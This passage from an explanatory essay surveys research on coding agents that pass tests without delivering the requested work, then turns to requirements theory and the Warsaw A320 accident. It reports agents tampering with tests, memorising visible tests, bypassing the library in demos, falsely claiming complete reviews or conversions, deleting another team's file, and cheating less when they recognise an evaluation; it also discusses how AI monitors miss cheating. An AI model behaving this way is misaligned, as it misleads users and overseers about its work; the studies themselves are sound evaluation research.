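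Zhao and colleagues call the difference between the two scores the "reward hacking gap", but it includes much that isn't reward hacking. They found deliberate exploits were rare. More often, an agent built each feature separately and the features didn't work together. For this reason, one database passed all the visible tests but only 35% of the hidden ones. The visible score was misleading, but the agent may simply have failed at the harder part of the job.

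A C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote under human supervision shows that a large gap between visible and hidden test scores can arise without any cheating. The compiler had passed an established public suite of more than 900 programs. It scored 97.8% on SpecBench's visible tests for this task and 83.3% on the hidden ones. In almost all the failures, it accepted an invalid program that it should have rejected. The public suite checks only that valid programs run correctly, so working towards it gave nobody a reason to add the missing error messages.

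Selecting work by test score can also favour a false pass. In another run on the compiler task, an agent first wrote a genuine compiler that scored 53% on the visible tests and 43% on the hidden ones. It later produced a version that had memorised the visible tests, scoring 97% on them and 0% on the hidden ones. The search program around the agent kept the second version because it had access only to the visible scores.

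Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSWE*, found even larger gaps when they asked coding agents to build other agents. For each of ten tasks that started from scratch, the coding agent received a full written description and two example cases for testing its work. An AI judge then graded the finished product on six unseen cases, on a scale from 0 to 100. Products that scored 90 or above on the examples averaged 9.9 on the unseen cases.

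This is partly because the examples covered only a small part of the description. The unseen cases checked requirements that were in the description but not in the examples, and a product that failed to start or ran out of time scored zero. Wang, Qian and colleagues found that many coding agents had fitted their code to the examples, while others had delivered code that looked complete but did no useful work. Giving the agents more examples or telling them to test the product changed the scores, but results on the unseen cases stayed low. The agents had been told what to build, so vague instructions can't account for the whole gap.

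Hidden tests don't reveal a copied solution, since a copy of the correct fix passes them too. Finding one requires a record of how the agent worked. Rogero reports that Cursor had an AI model review 731 runs of Claude Opus 4.8 Max on SWE-bench Pro in June 2026. The reviewing model judged that 63% of the successful runs had retrieved a known solution instead of working one out. If an agent passed 80% of the tasks and the same share held, it would have worked out the solution to about 30% of the tasks. It might have been able to solve some of the tasks whose solutions it retrieved.

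Cursor sells a coding tool, so it has a commercial interest in how people compare coding models, and its figure depends on an AI model's judgement. But OpenAI's audits and Artificial Analysis's decision to drop SWE-bench Pro also suggest that known solutions are a serious problem for benchmarks built from public code.

### Do more capable models cheat more?

Rogero concludes that more capable models cheat in more sophisticated ways, but that results are mixed on whether they cheat more often. Zhong and colleagues found that stronger models generally cheated more, although newer Claude models cheated less than an older one. Cursor's review found a similar trend, except among GPT models. In contrast, Zhao and colleagues found that stronger models had smaller gaps between visible and hidden scores. On METR's software tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had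 tested with the same setup.

Much of this disagreement probably comes from differences in what the studies measured. A more capable model is better at finding shortcuts but needs them less, because it can solve more tasks properly. Ability can only help an agent cheat on Zhong and colleagues' impossible tasks, but on SpecBench it also helps the agent build something that works, which narrows the gap. Thaman's results fit this explanation, since some models that didn't cheat on the standard tasks cheated on harder versions.

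Developers' training choices also matter, and the newest results suggest they can matter more than a model's ability. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 1.1% for its GPT-6.2 Sol, compared with 8.0% and 18.6% for two versions of Google's Gemini 4. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models with the lowest rates.

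*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) explains that the test uses 25 scenarios in 11 environments. The test counts both tampering with a scorer and reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose or crosses a boundary. In one scenario, an agent asked to free disk space deleted a file that another team was using. The rates therefore cover more than passing tests with wrong work, and they aren't directly comparable with those from ImpossibleBench.

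The December results are still a marked change from July 2026, when all five leading models that AISI tested on cybersecurity tasks cheated at least sometimes. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most did not admit it when asked. TechRadar's article on the December results, *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026), is subtitled "The end of reward hacking?"

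One reason for doubt is that a model may behave better when it recognises a test. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, ran Fable 5.2 in an environment designed to tempt agents into cheating. Adding a line saying the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut its cheating rate from 34% to 7%. The same line only cut the earlier Fable 5.1's rate from 57% to 53%. On a wider set of environments, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time and Opus 5.5 about 30%, compared with the 4.1% that Gray Swan found for each.

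The comparison between the two Fable models comes from a single environment, and peralice describes the work as very tentative. But *why do models task game* reports a related effect in another developer's model, DeepSeek v4 Pro. Whether it gamed a task depended partly on what it believed about oversight and the grader's ability. The low rates in Gray Swan's test are good evidence that developers can greatly reduce visible cheating, but weaker evidence about how models behave when they believe nobody will check their work.

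### Remedies and their limits

Hiding the tests removes the most direct way to work towards them. When Zhong and colleagues hid them, agents passed almost none of the impossible tasks, but they also solved fewer of the original ones because they had lost useful feedback. Letting agents read but not edit the tests restored their performance on the original tasks, but it didn't stop them from fitting their work to the tests.

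Showing agents more tests has mixed results. When Zhao and colleagues added visible tests that combined features, the gap on one database task fell from 35 to 9 percentage points, but on the C compiler it grew by 25 points. More tests seem to help when an agent can do the work but lacks a reason to, and to help less when the work is too hard.

Clearer instructions can greatly reduce cheating, but they don't always. On contest problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time when Zhong and colleagues told it to follow the specification and pass all the tests, but only 1% of the time when they told it to stop and report any faulty tests. On the SWE-bench tasks, stricter instructions lowered GPT-5's cheating rate only from 66% to 54%. In 2025, METR tried four additions to the instructions for one task, including a plain request not to cheat. In 20 runs with each addition, o3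 still planned to cheat at least 70% of the time. When METR asked o3 whether one such plan was what the user intended, it answered no all ten times, so misunderstanding was not the main problem.

Giving agents an acceptable way to give up can reduce cheating. When Zhong and colleagues let agents end a task by asking for human help, GPT-5's cheating rate on the contradictory SWE-bench tasks fell from 54% to 9%, and o3's fell from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1 improved much less. When an agent stops to ask for help, its user also learns about the conflict sooner.

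Another AI model can read the record of an attempt and look for cheating. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) found that this worked very well in clear cases on contest problems, and that hidden tests added little to it. AI monitors caught 86% to 89% of the cheating on Zhong and colleagues' contest problems, but only 42% to 65% on the larger SWE-bench projects. Some of the cheating they missed came with a plausible excuse, such as keeping the software compatible with older versions.

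Using a monitor in training can also favour cheating that the monitor misses, if the model loses reward only when it is caught. METR therefore suggests repairing the scoring program when an exploit is detected, instead of punishing the model. This is safer, but it is slower because people have to find and fix each weakness. NIST, the US standards agency, likewise advises evaluators to look for loopholes in their tasks, since models may have learned to exploit them in training.

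*The Verification Horizon*, a paper from the Qwen team, argues that no single kind of reward check is enough. A good check would be practical to run at the scale of training, reflect what the user wants and remain reliable as the model gets better at satisfying it. Tests are practical at that scale and fairly hard to fool, but they cover only a small part of what the user wants. AI judges can consider more of it and are still practical to run, but a stronger model may learn to exploit them. Human experts can judge well and are hard to fool, but there are too few of them to grade every attempt.

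The team proposes combining checks and continuing to revise them as the model improves. It used an AI judge to remove training tasks with unclear statements or mismatched tests, which improved results on two of three benchmarks and left the third about the same. It also monitored how the model reached its solutions. The team's experiments can't prove the forecast that every check will eventually fail, but they show that combining checks can work much better than using tests alone.

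With the task filter and the monitor in place, the share of tasks that the model resolved by reward hacking fell from 28.57% to 0.56% across three versions of SWE-bench. The share it resolved legitimately rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. The total pass rate, which includes both, fell from 68.8% to 61.1%, so anyone looking only at passes would have concluded that the model had become worse.

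## Tested behaviour without the requested product

The third premise is that the tests check what was requested. Tests check behaviour, meaning what a program does when run on some input. The person who sets a task usually wants a deliverable they can use in a particular way, such as a function that other programs can call. A submission can behave correctly on every input and still not contain that deliverable.

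Suppose the company wants to use split_bill in several of its apps, and the programmer tests it through a demo page. Each test enters a total and a number of people, presses a button and reads the shares from the screen. An agent submits this code:

```
# the library
def split_bill(total, people):
    pass    # does nothing

# the demo page
def on_button_press(total, people):
    share, left = divmod(total, people)
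    show([share + 1] * left + [share] * (people - left))
```

The page shows the right shares for every bill because the code behind the button does the arithmetic itself. But another app that calls split_bill gets nothing back.

### A library tested through a demo

Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026), three Microsoft researchers, found in *Building to the Test* that coding agents did much the same on a realistic task. The agents had to rebuild a data table from Fluent UI, Microsoft's collection of ready-made interface components. Users can sort and resize the table's columns, select rows and move between cells with the keyboard. The original runs on React, a framework for building web pages. The new version had to be a library for another framework, Angular, that developers could use in their own applications. The instructions asked for "standalone, reusable building blocks" and ruled out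 "monolithic demos".

The original table's code, about 5,800 lines, served as the specification, which avoided the vague issue descriptions that complicated the audits of SWE-bench. Each of the suite's 222 tests checks one behaviour of the original, for example that clicking a column heading twice sorts the column in descending order. The original passes all 222, so a faithful copy would too.

A table component does nothing until an application puts it on a page with some data. The tests click, drag and type on a page in a web browser, so they run on a demo application, which is also how Fluent UI's own developers work. A good demo contains little code of its own, because it passes each click to the library and displays the result. But a test that checks for correctly sorted rows passes whether the library or the demo sorted them.

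Ma and colleagues used GitHub's Copilot command-line agent with two models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. Each model did the task three times under each of three conditions, for a total of 18 runs. In the first condition, the agent had no access to the tests. In the second, it could run them any number of times but saw only their names and results, and its instructions described them as "a development aid, not as the goal". In the third, the instructions left out that warning and some other guidance, and told the agent to verify its work with the tests.

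The researchers then audited four parts of each library: selection, sorting, resizing and keyboard navigation. They classed a part as in use if the demo called the library's code for it, dead if the library had such code but the demo contained its own version and never called the library's, and absent if the library had no code that did the job. They counted doubtful cases as in use.

| Model and condition | Scores out of 222 | Parts dead or absent, out of four |
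|---|---|---|
| Claude, no tests | 177, 165, 189 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Claude, tests with warning | 222, 222, 222 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Claude, tests without warning | 222, 222, 222 | 0, 1, 3 |
| GPT, no tests | 148, 166, 173 | 0, 0, 0 |
| GPT, tests with warning | 221, 222, 161 | 3, 3, 0 |
| GPT, tests without warning | 222, 221, 221 | 3, 4, 3 |

Without the tests, the agents built real libraries that lacked between 33 and 74 of the tested behaviours. They checked their work with small tests of their own but never tried the table in a browser as a user would. One agent considered a browser test and decided it didn't need one.

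Access to the tests made the tested behaviour nearly perfect. When Claude had the tests, it ran the suite at least 35 times per run and worked for 65 to 221 minutes, compared with 17 to 27 minutes without them. The one low score came from a GPT run that had access to the tests but never used them. It finished in about nine minutes and delivered a real library that scored 161.

In seven of the 12 runs with access to the tests, at least one part of the library was unused or missing. These runs can't be identified from their scores, because the library was fully in use in only four of the eight runs that scored a perfect 222. Even those four lacked the file that Angular developers use to package a library for others. All three of Claude's libraries from the first condition had that file.

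Keyboard navigation was the exception. The library's code for it was in use in 10 of the 11 runs that used the tests. Ma and colleagues suggest that the structure of the original React version may explain this. It supplies navigation as a handler to attach to the page, but sorting and selection as objects that hold data for the application to manage. Perhaps the agents used the library wherever that was the easiest way to pass, but the study didn't test this.

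### Emptying the library's code

Someone reading the code could overlook an indirect link between a demo and its library, so Ma and colleagues checked the audit with an ablation. This means removing one component to see what depends on it. They emptied the method that did the library's work but kept its name and inputs so that the program would still build. Then they reran the tests for that part.

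A GPT run and a Claude run both scored 222, including all 29 tests of column resizing. Emptying the resizing method in GPT's library left all 29 tests passing. The same change in Claude's library made 12 of them fail, because dragging the edge of a column no longer changed its width.

The researchers did this for all 12 dead parts, and no test result changed. As a further check, they emptied the keyboard navigation code in two libraries whose demos did use it, which caused 15 of 34 tests to fail in one and 7 of 34 in the other. The method is easy enough for ordinary use. Anyone who can identify the code that is supposed to do a job can disable it and see whether any tests fail.

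A dead part isn't necessarily broken. GPT's resizing code might work once a developer connects it to an application, but the tests never depended on it, so the 29 passes don't show whether it does. Of the 20 parts that failed the audit, 12 were dead and eight were absent. The absent ones came from three runs, all without the warning, in which the agent clearly did not deliver what the instructions asked for. One of those runs produced a single file of 1,758 lines and no library. In the other four runs, the agent delivered library code that the suite had never tested.

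### Did the demo invite the problem?

The setup may explain the result, because a test suite that grades a demo rewards work on the demo. Ma and colleagues reply that nobody can test how a library behaves without an application that uses it, and that a capable agent should know that this is standard practice. The task statement required reusable parts in every condition, and four Claude runs satisfied both the statement and the tests.

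This shows that the agents could have done better, but the setup may still have affected the result. An agent that ran the suite learned at once which behaviours were missing, but got no feedback on whether the demo was using the library. Adding a check for this to the feedback might have removed most of the problem.

The researchers could also have tested every library through a demo of their own. The task statement would then have had to name the library's functions, or the tests would have rejected good work for using other names, as the Pylint test did. They did write demos for the six libraries from the first condition, each 1,240 to 3,392 lines of code long. One demo at first supplied navigation behaviour that the library lacked, and removing that behaviour from the demo lowered the score from 170 to 148.

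These demos also make the conditions harder to compare. The researchers wrote the demos to call the library, so the demos could not bypass it, which partly explains the zeros for the runs without tests. One Claude library from those runs had no code for arrow-key navigation, yet the audit counted none of its parts as absent.

The study used one task, two models and three runs per condition, so it can't show how common the problem is, and Ma and colleagues leave that question open. It does show that the problem can occur with fair tests. The problem should be rarer when tests call the requested code directly, as the four original bill-splitting tests did.

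By the definition used so far, a submission without the requested library is a false pass. The false passes in earlier sections gave a wrong result on some input, so a new test with that input could expose them. Here, however, the demo may be right on every input, so someone has to examine how the code fits together. If the library works but the demo never calls it, the submission isn't a false pass, because the agent has delivered the product, though the pass is not evidence that it did.

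Ma and colleagues also distinguish this behaviour from reward hacking, since the agents didn't exploit a flaw in the tests and the demos did what the tests checked. That seems right for some runs. An agent that writes a complete sorting service and then repeats its logic in the demo gains no points from the duplication, so carelessness is a more likely explanation than gaming. Other runs are closer to reward hacking. In one, GPT planned to "implement only the behavior the harness can observe" and delivered a library with no working selection, sorting or resizing.

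### Code that passes today

A deliverable can also include qualities that tests of its current behaviour don't check. The company may want split_bill to handle tips or unequal shares next year, so it needs code that a programmer can extend.

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 36 problems, divided into 196 stages, in which they repeatedly extended their own code. In one problem, the agent writes a program that searches Python files for text. Later stages add two more languages, then searches based on the structure of the code, automatic corrections, and finally another three languages. An agent that builds its program around Python has to rewrite much of it later. At each stage, the agent receives the new instructions and its existing code, but not the tests or the earlier conversation.

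Each of the 15 models failed at least one test at some stage of every problem. The best, GPT-5.5, passed the tests of the main features at 66.8% of stages, all the new tests at 28.1%, and the whole suite, including the tests from earlier stages, at 14.8%.

Orlanski and colleagues also measured what they call structural erosion, the tendency of a program's complexity to collect in a few large functions. They give each function *f* a mass,

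mass(*f*) = CC(*f*) × √SLOC(*f*),

where SLOC is its number of lines of code and CC is its cyclomatic complexity, the number of independent paths through it. Erosion is the share of the total mass in functions whose complexity is above 10. Suppose a program has one function of 100 lines with a complexity of 20, and four functions of 25 lines with a complexity of 5 each. The large function has a mass of 200 and the small ones have 25 each, so erosion is 200/300, or 67%.

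The agents' code averaged 68%, compared with 34% for 473 open-source Python projects. Erosion rose in 77% of the agents' attempts and in 53% of the projects' histories. In one attempt, the main function in Claude Opus 4.7's code grew from 38 to 240 lines over eight stages, and its complexity rose from 13 to 92. The function handled each of seven command-line options with two nearly identical branches, although one shared function could have handled them all.

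Telling agents to avoid such habits improved their code but not their test scores. With these instructions, GPT-5.5's average erosion fell from 49% to 21%, but the share of stages at which it passed the whole test suite also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%. A company choosing between the two prompts by test score would have picked the one that produced messier code.

It is less clear whether the mess does any harm. Erosion at one stage had almost no correlation with the next stage's pass rate (−0.02) and only a weak correlation with its cost (0.17). The number of lines predicted both better (−0.21 and 0.50).

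Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, also found that agents do much worse on long sequences of requests, but attributes this to undetected mistakes. On average, ten agents completed 95% of requests given one at a time and 51% of requests in chains of 20, where each built on the last. Once checked, the agents' code was nearly as good a basis for later requests as human code. But a request that built on a missed mistake failed about twice as often, and the agents rarely found the mistake later. Telling an agent that its work was wrong and giving it one chance to fix it raised the completion rate for chains to 59%.

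False passes seem to damage later work more than untidy code does, at least over 20 requests. Neither study lasted long enough to show what happens when people maintain such code for years.

### Reports of work not done

If the tests don't show whether the deliverable exists, a busy user will probably rely on the agent's final report. In the GPT run that put everything in one file, the agent reported delivering "standalone table primitives, sorting, selection, resizing". In another run, the agent listed its library's selection, sorting and sizing services, which existed, but didn't mention that the demo used none of them.

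For some tasks, the deliverable is a report. A company that orders a security review wants a list of faults and an account of how much of the program the reviewer examined. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, tested agents on tasks of this kind with a benchmark called OverclaimBench. They gave 12 models five review tasks, including a security audit of a billing service and a check of a collection of mathematical proofs. They planted one to four defects in each task and asked the agent to report how it had scoped its review. The files were always short enough for the model to take in all at once.

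A program then searched the record of the agent's actions to see which files it had read. It counted a file as read if the record contained even one line found only in that file. Even by this lenient standard, agents left at least one file unread in 774 of 1,140 runs (67.9%). In 409 of those runs the agent falsely claimed a complete review, in 213 it didn't mention the gap, and in 152 it admitted the review was incomplete. Agents opened every file in the other 366 runs. Even if all 366 of those reports claimed a complete review, more than half of all such claims across the 1,140 runs would be false.

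Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the planted defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that had opened every file. Agents that admitted to an incomplete review missed even more, 76.8%, but their users knew that someone still had to check the rest.

Smyth and colleagues also required some agents to split the material among subagents, additional agents that each review one part. This increased the number of complete reviews. But when a review was incomplete, the report did not disclose this 83% to 100% of the time, depending on the model. More capable models did not disclose the gaps more often. A possible cause is training that rewards a convincing report without checking the work behind it, though the study did not test this.

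These rates are probably much higher than in everyday use. Smyth and colleagues designed the tasks to demand thoroughness, because simpler collections of files didn't reliably produce false claims. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) found severe misrepresentation of success in about 2% of 8,600 real coding sessions. In one session, the agent deleted a test that it couldn't convert, then reported that it had converted the set. The 2% excludes milder cases and covers sessions of every kind, including many that would have given the agent little reason to exaggerate.

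A false report can also take time and effort to sort out. Zhang (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, studied real conversations in which agents later admitted that a report was wrong. Overstated success was the most common fault. Dealing with a faulty report took an average of 4.3 more messages from the user and about 13 minutes.

Admissions of failure seem much more reliable than claims of success. Wang, Qian and colleagues compared coding agents' final reports with the records of their work and found that the records contradicted nine reports. In all nine, the agent had claimed completion. The records contradicted none of the 21 reports in which agents admitted partial completion or failure. In four of the nine false reports, the agent vouched for code that had never run in its final form. A user could have discovered this from the record without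 judging the code.

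## Solving the wrong problem

The fourth premise is that the task statement correctly describes the need. An agent can do everything the statement asks, in a usable form, and still leave the need unmet because the statement asks for the wrong thing.

Suppose the bill-splitting app resends a payment request when a phone's connection is slow, and the company's server charges the card for both requests. Users complain that some payments appear twice in their history. A manager assumes that the history page has a display error and asks an agent to make it show each payment once, but users need to be charged only once for each meal.

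The work may or may not satisfy the problem statement, and the statement may or may not describe the right problem, so there are four combinations.

| | The statement asks for one charge per meal | The statement asks for one history entry per payment |
|---|---|---|
| The work does what the statement says | The server recognises a repeated request and charges the card once. | The page hides the second entry. Users still pay twice. |
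| The work does not do what the statement says | The server also refuses genuine second payments, such as another round of coffee at the same price. | The page also hides genuine second payments. Users still pay twice. |

The rows show whether an agent's work behaves correctly, and the columns show how the problem is framed. Better tests can move the work from the bottom row to the top, but not from the right column to the left.

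The top right cell is a correct fix for a symptom, but it leaves the cause in place. It may be worse than no fix, since users can no longer see that they paid twice. An agent that ignored its instructions and repaired the server instead would meet the need but fail the task, because the test would load two identical records and check that the page shows only one.

Here the manager chose the wrong problem. When a request is vaguer, the agent has to do more to define the problem itself. If the manager had written only "Some payments show up twice, please fix this", the agent would have had to choose which problem to solve, and it could have compared the history page with the card company's records before changing anything.

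### Requirements, specifications and the world

In 1997, the software researchers Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson published an exact account of how a program can meet its specification and still fail. They separated the machine, meaning the computer and its software, from the environment, the part of the world that the project is about. Zave writes that for requirements, the environment "is not the most important thing—it is the only thing". The University of Waterloo's *Terminology* gives their definitions of three kinds of statement:

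- A requirement, *R*, expresses what the customer wants to be true of the environment.
- Domain knowledge, *K*, describes what is true of the environment without the machine or in spite of it.
- A specification, *S*, describes behaviour that programmers can implement directly and that should help to satisfy the requirement.

The three belong together in the relation

*K*, *S* ⊢ *R*.

The symbol ⊢ means that *R* follows logically from *K* and *S*. A specification alone never guarantees the requirement, because the machine can affect most of the world only indirectly.

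*The meaning of requirements* (Jackson, 1997) illustrates this with the software for a lift. The customer wants the lift to stop level with the floor, but the software can only switch the motor and read a sensor. The sensor turns on when the rising lift is 8.25 inches below the floor, and the lift rises another 8 inches after the motor turns off. If the software switches the motor off when the sensor turns on, the lift stops a quarter of an inch below the floor, which is close enough.

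Now suppose that wear in the machinery lets the lift rise 12 inches after the motor stops. The same software would leave it 3.75 inches too high. The program still meets *S*, and the customer still wants *R*, but part of *K* is now false.

The double payments have the same structure. The customer should be charged once per meal, but the server was specified to charge the card once per request, and it does this perfectly. The programmers didn't notice that protection against duplicate charges was missing because they assumed that a phone sends one request per meal, which is false on a slow connection.

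Some requirements can't be met by software alone. Jackson imagines a customer who wants the lift to cancel a passenger's request if that passenger gets out early. Ordinary lift buttons don't identify who pressed them, so the software can't determine which request to cancel. An agent could write a cancellation function that passes tests using a made-up passenger number, but the function would be useless until the building had different equipment.

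### The braking logic in the Warsaw accident

On 14 September 1993, an Airbus A320 ran off the end of a wet runway in Warsaw and hit an earth bank. Two of the 70 people on board died. Jackson made the aircraft's braking logic into a teaching example, and other textbooks have repeated it.

Reverse thrust directs the force of the engines forwards to slow an aircraft after landing. Using it in the air would be catastrophic, so software keeps it locked until the aircraft is on the ground. In Jackson's simplified version, the requirement is that reverse thrust should be available exactly when the aircraft is moving along the runway. The software can't observe this directly, but it receives pulses from a sensor on the wheels. Writing ⇔ for "exactly when", the argument for the design has three steps:

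- *S*: reverse thrust is available ⇔ the sensor sends pulses
- *K*<sub>1</sub>: the sensor sends pulses ⇔ the wheels are turning
- *K*<sub>2</sub>: the wheels are turning ⇔ the aircraft is moving along the runway

Together they imply the requirement. But on a wet runway, the tyres can hydroplane, sliding on a film of water without turning. *K*<sub>2</sub> is then false, and reverse thrust stays locked while the aircraft is running out of runway.

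The real system also controlled the spoilers, panels on the wings that help slow the aircraft after landing. The spoilers could deploy if each of the two main landing gear legs carried at least 6.3 tons, or if the wheels were turning faster than 72 knots. Reverse thrust required that load on both legs, regardless of wheel speed. The pilots could not override either rule.

The crew had received a report of a crosswind, so they landed with the aircraft tilted to the right, which was the correct procedure for that wind. But the report was out of date, and a tailwind was now pushing the aircraft along the runway. The right wheels touched down first and the left wheels nine seconds later, when the aircraft was past the runway's halfway point. Until then the left leg carried no load, and hydroplaning kept the wheel speed below 72 knots. The designers had assumed that an aircraft on the ground would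 meet at least one of the two conditions, but this one met neither during those nine seconds.

The textbook section *11.2 Reliability requirements* reports the inquiry's finding that the braking software had worked as specified. Investigators attributed the accident mainly to the crew's decisions and listed the braking logic as a contributing cause, so better software might not have been enough to prevent it. In a discussion archived by the University of Bielefeld, Mellor points out that the manufacturer could have fixed the problem by changing the program or by making the landing gear switch close under a smaller load.

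### Why tests derived from the specification cannot help

Suppose an engineer had tested the spoiler rule as thoroughly as possible. Its two true-or-false conditions give four cases, and the specification defines the expected result for each.

| At least 6.3 tons on each main leg | Wheels faster than 72 knots | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Spoilers can deploy |
| Yes | No | Spoilers can deploy |
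| No | Yes | Spoilers can deploy |
| No | No | Spoilers stay locked |

The aircraft at Warsaw was in the fourth case. Its software kept the spoilers locked, so the engineer would have passed it and failed a program that released them in time.

More test cases of the same kind would not have helped. Each one gives the program some sensor readings and compares its response with *S*. The comparison doesn't use *K* or *R*, so the result would be the same whether the assumptions about runways were true or false, and it is no evidence for either. Nor can such tests show whether a requirement is mistaken, as with the tests for the manager's history page.

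Finding an error in *K* requires checking it against the world, for instance by landing an aircraft on a wet runway with one wheel down. Simulation is cheaper. Foretellix's *It's the spec bugs that kill you* (2015), by a company that sells testing tools, proposes simulating the whole system, including pilots, weather and equipment, and varying them at random to find dangerous combinations. This can work if the people who build the simulator include the right facts. The Warsaw software would have passed again in a simulation where wheels always turn on the runway.

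Foretellix also retells an example that Jackson used in talks. A US soldier in Afghanistan entered the coordinates of a target for an air strike into a GPS receiver, noticed that the battery was low, changed it and pressed "Fire". The battery change had reset the coordinates to the receiver's own position, and the strike killed the soldier and three others. Foretellix thinks the programmer probably implemented the specification correctly and tested the device against it. The current position is a sensible default for a navigation device, and a test of that default would have passed. To notice the mistake, someone has to consider that the battery may run out in the middle of a job.

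Even a test that checks the real world may check the wrong part of it. During the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant, an indicator light showed that a valve was shut when it was open. Jackson explains that the light showed whether current was flowing to the electromagnet that moved the valve. A test that compared the light with the current would have found no fault.

### Requests with the details removed

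In these accidents, the people who wrote the specification had overlooked something. Agents more often face a simpler problem, where the person making the request knows a relevant fact but leaves it out. An agent could ask for it. In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) measured how often agents ask and how much asking helps.

They had GPT-4o shorten each of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified, keeping the technical terms but dropping much of the detail, especially code and error messages. They then ran each agent with the full issue, with the short version, and with the short version plus the chance to question a simulated user. GPT-4o played the user. It had the full issue and a list of the files to change, and had to answer "I don't have that information" to any question these didn't cover. The tests were the same in all three conditions.

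The agents almost never asked a question unless their instructions mentioned that they could. A separate experiment gave each agent either the full or the short version of an issue and varied the instructions. The neutral instructions said the agent could ask if anything was unclear, and the strongest said asking was critical to success.

| Model | Neutral: asked about short issues | Neutral: asked about full issues | Strongest: asked about short issues | Strongest: asked about full issues |
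|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56% | 8% | 82% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 19% | 0% | 90% | 36% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 3% | 0% | 34% | 6% |
| DeepSeek-v2 | 69% | 30% | 6% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 43% | 46% | 94% | 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A good agent would ask questions whenever an issue is missing details, and only then. Whether Llama asked had almost nothing to do with whether details were missing. DeepSeek asked less when its instructions encouraged questions more strongly. Qwen 3 Coder never asked, although it is strong at programming.

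Unnecessary questions matter because most requests may be clear enough without them. If 20 of 100 requests lacked vital details, Claude Sonnet 3.5 under the strongest instructions would ask about 18 of them, but also about 29 of the 80 complete ones, and its user would soon stop reading the questions. Claude Sonnet 4 would ask about 16 of the incomplete requests and only two or three of the complete ones.

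To measure how much asking helps, Vijayvargiya and colleagues required every model to ask questions. Each model then resolved more of the short issues than it had without asking, with relative gains of up to 74%, but none did as well as it had with the full issues. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its full-issue performance, compared with 59% for DeepSeek and 54% for Llama.

The Claude Sonnet models searched the code first and then asked roughly four questions, mostly about how the program should behave. DeepSeek often asked about details of the code that a user would not know. Asking good questions did not guarantee that a model would resolve the issue. By one measure, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Claude Haiku 3.5 got almost the same amount of information from the user, but Sonnet resolved 39.6% of the issues and Haiku resolved 26.8%.

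These models are old, and newer ones may ask more sensibly. The short issues were also vaguer than most real ones, and a simulated user with the full text is more patient than a busy colleague. However, Qwen 3 Coder sometimes filled the gaps from its own knowledge, and it may have memorized some of these public issues in training. That would raise its score without questions and make asking look less useful than it is.

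*Asking What Matters* (2026) measures how much different kinds of information contribute to success on software tasks, and uses the results to train a model to ask for useful information that the user can supply. This is a sensible aim, since DeepSeek wasted turns on unanswerable questions.

In all these experiments, the user has the missing answer. But if the agent asks the manager of the bill-splitting app whether the history page should show one entry per payment, the manager will say yes, because the manager wrongly believes that the page is at fault. Asking a question can recover a detail that someone left out, but it won't correct a user's false belief that is also written into the task statement. The agent has to check the belief itself, in this case by looking at the charges.

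### Tasks that need judgement

Benchmarks seldom require an agent to decide what is worth doing. The journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* that benchmarks use well-defined tasks with easily verified results. At work, people may not know what task needs doing, their goals may change during a project, and they may disagree afterwards about whether it went well.

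In November 2026, METR published results for both kinds of work. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models' abilities relevant to AI research are improving quickly and becoming harder to measure. METR rates a task's difficulty by how long people take to finish it. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's coverage, reports that the length of task the leading models could complete doubled every four months in METR's original results.

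METR also set tasks that no program could score. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers judged the designs. An evaluation can run without errors and still measure something nobody needs to know, so a model has to choose a worthwhile question as well as write working code. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments.

METR's grades on the design task show that the models' work improved a good deal in a year and is now barely acceptable. Newsroom America quotes the grades as "borderline above the bar" for newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 and "clearly below the bar" for models of a year earlier. The same article reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Both can be true if a design can clear METR's bar without being one its staff would use, but the grades are the better guide to the results. The models did worse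 than people on the philosophical arguments.

There is only limited evidence that agents are good at solving problems but bad at choosing them. The design task doesn't isolate framing, because METR had already decided that it wanted an evaluation, and a design can also fall short because of poor execution. Newsroom America reports OpenAI's finding that its models do worse on real tasks from its employees than on METR's original tasks. However, the real tasks are both harder to do and harder to verify, and people disagree about how to interpret the gap. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such work to remain difficult to establish.

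### Is framing only specification that nobody has written down?

One could argue that a wrong framing is just an incomplete specification, and that the remedy is to write more. Each failure so far came from a missing sentence. "Charge each meal once, even if the phone repeats the request" would have sent the agent to the server. "The spoilers must deploy after a landing on one wheel on a wet runway" would have given the engineer at least one test that the Warsaw software failed.

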